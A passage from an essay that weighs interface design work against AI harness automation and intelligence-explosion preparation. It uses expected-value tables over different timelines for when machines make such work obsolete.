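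Harnesses are easier to test than interfaces. On tasks with checkable answers, a computer can score a new harness, so an AI system could try thousands of versions and keep the best. Testing an interface is slower because it requires people who have not seen it before. Companies may therefore automate harness design long before interface testing. Measuring what an interface adds would require changing the screen while keeping the people and the model the same, then counting how many of the model's errors people catch.

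### How long an interface has to pay off

The value of an interface also depends on how long people will use it. Suppose a project takes 2 years and then yields 1 unit of benefit a year until machines make it pointless. It yields 1 unit if that happens 3 years after the project starts, 8 units if it happens after 10 years, and 38 if it happens after 40.

The table compares two people who disagree about the dates. One gives the three cases probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The other expects machines to take over sooner and gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. Each figure in the last two columns is a case's yield multiplied by its probability.

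| Years left | Yield | At 30%, 40% and 30% | At 70%, 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 38 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| Expected total | | 14.9 | 6.1 |

Most of the value in both columns comes from the 40-year case, about 77% for the first person and 62% for the second. The second person thinks the project will very likely be useful for only a year, but a 10% chance of 38 good years outweighs that. Licklider reasoned similarly when he defended his partnership between people and computers without knowing whether it would last 10 years or 500.

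The example overstates the value of most interface work, because few programs stay useful for 38 years. If the project would be outdated after 10 years of use anyway, the totals fall to 6.5 and 3.3 units. The 40-year case then accounts for 46% of the value for the first person and 30% for the second. Work with lasting results, such as a principle designers can apply to many later machines, fits the original example better than a screen for one product does.

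Neither total shows whether the project is the best use of the designers' time. They might instead be able to prepare for an intelligence explosion, which we can assume would help only if machines take over in 3 years. For the first person, preparation is the better choice if it would be worth more than about 50 units in that case (14.9 ÷ 0.3). For the second, the threshold is about 9 units (6.1 ÷ 0.7). A small chance of preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than either figure. But if Noah Smith is right that people can do little to prevent an explosion or make one safe, preparation might be worth almost nothing, and the interface would be the better choice even for someone who expects the explosion soon.

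A designer who is excellent at testing screens may have little to add to AI safety research, and the hundredth person to join a field usually contributes less than the tenth. The comparison should therefore be between what these designers would add to each field, not between the total value of the fields.

Some projects, such as a tool that helps people understand code written by AI researchers' agents, are interface work and would also be useful preparation for an intelligence explosion. Such a tool benefits most from being finished quickly. If designers could complete the project in the example in 3 months instead of 2 years, its yield would rise from 1 unit to 2.75 in the 3-year case, but by less than 5% in the 40-year case.
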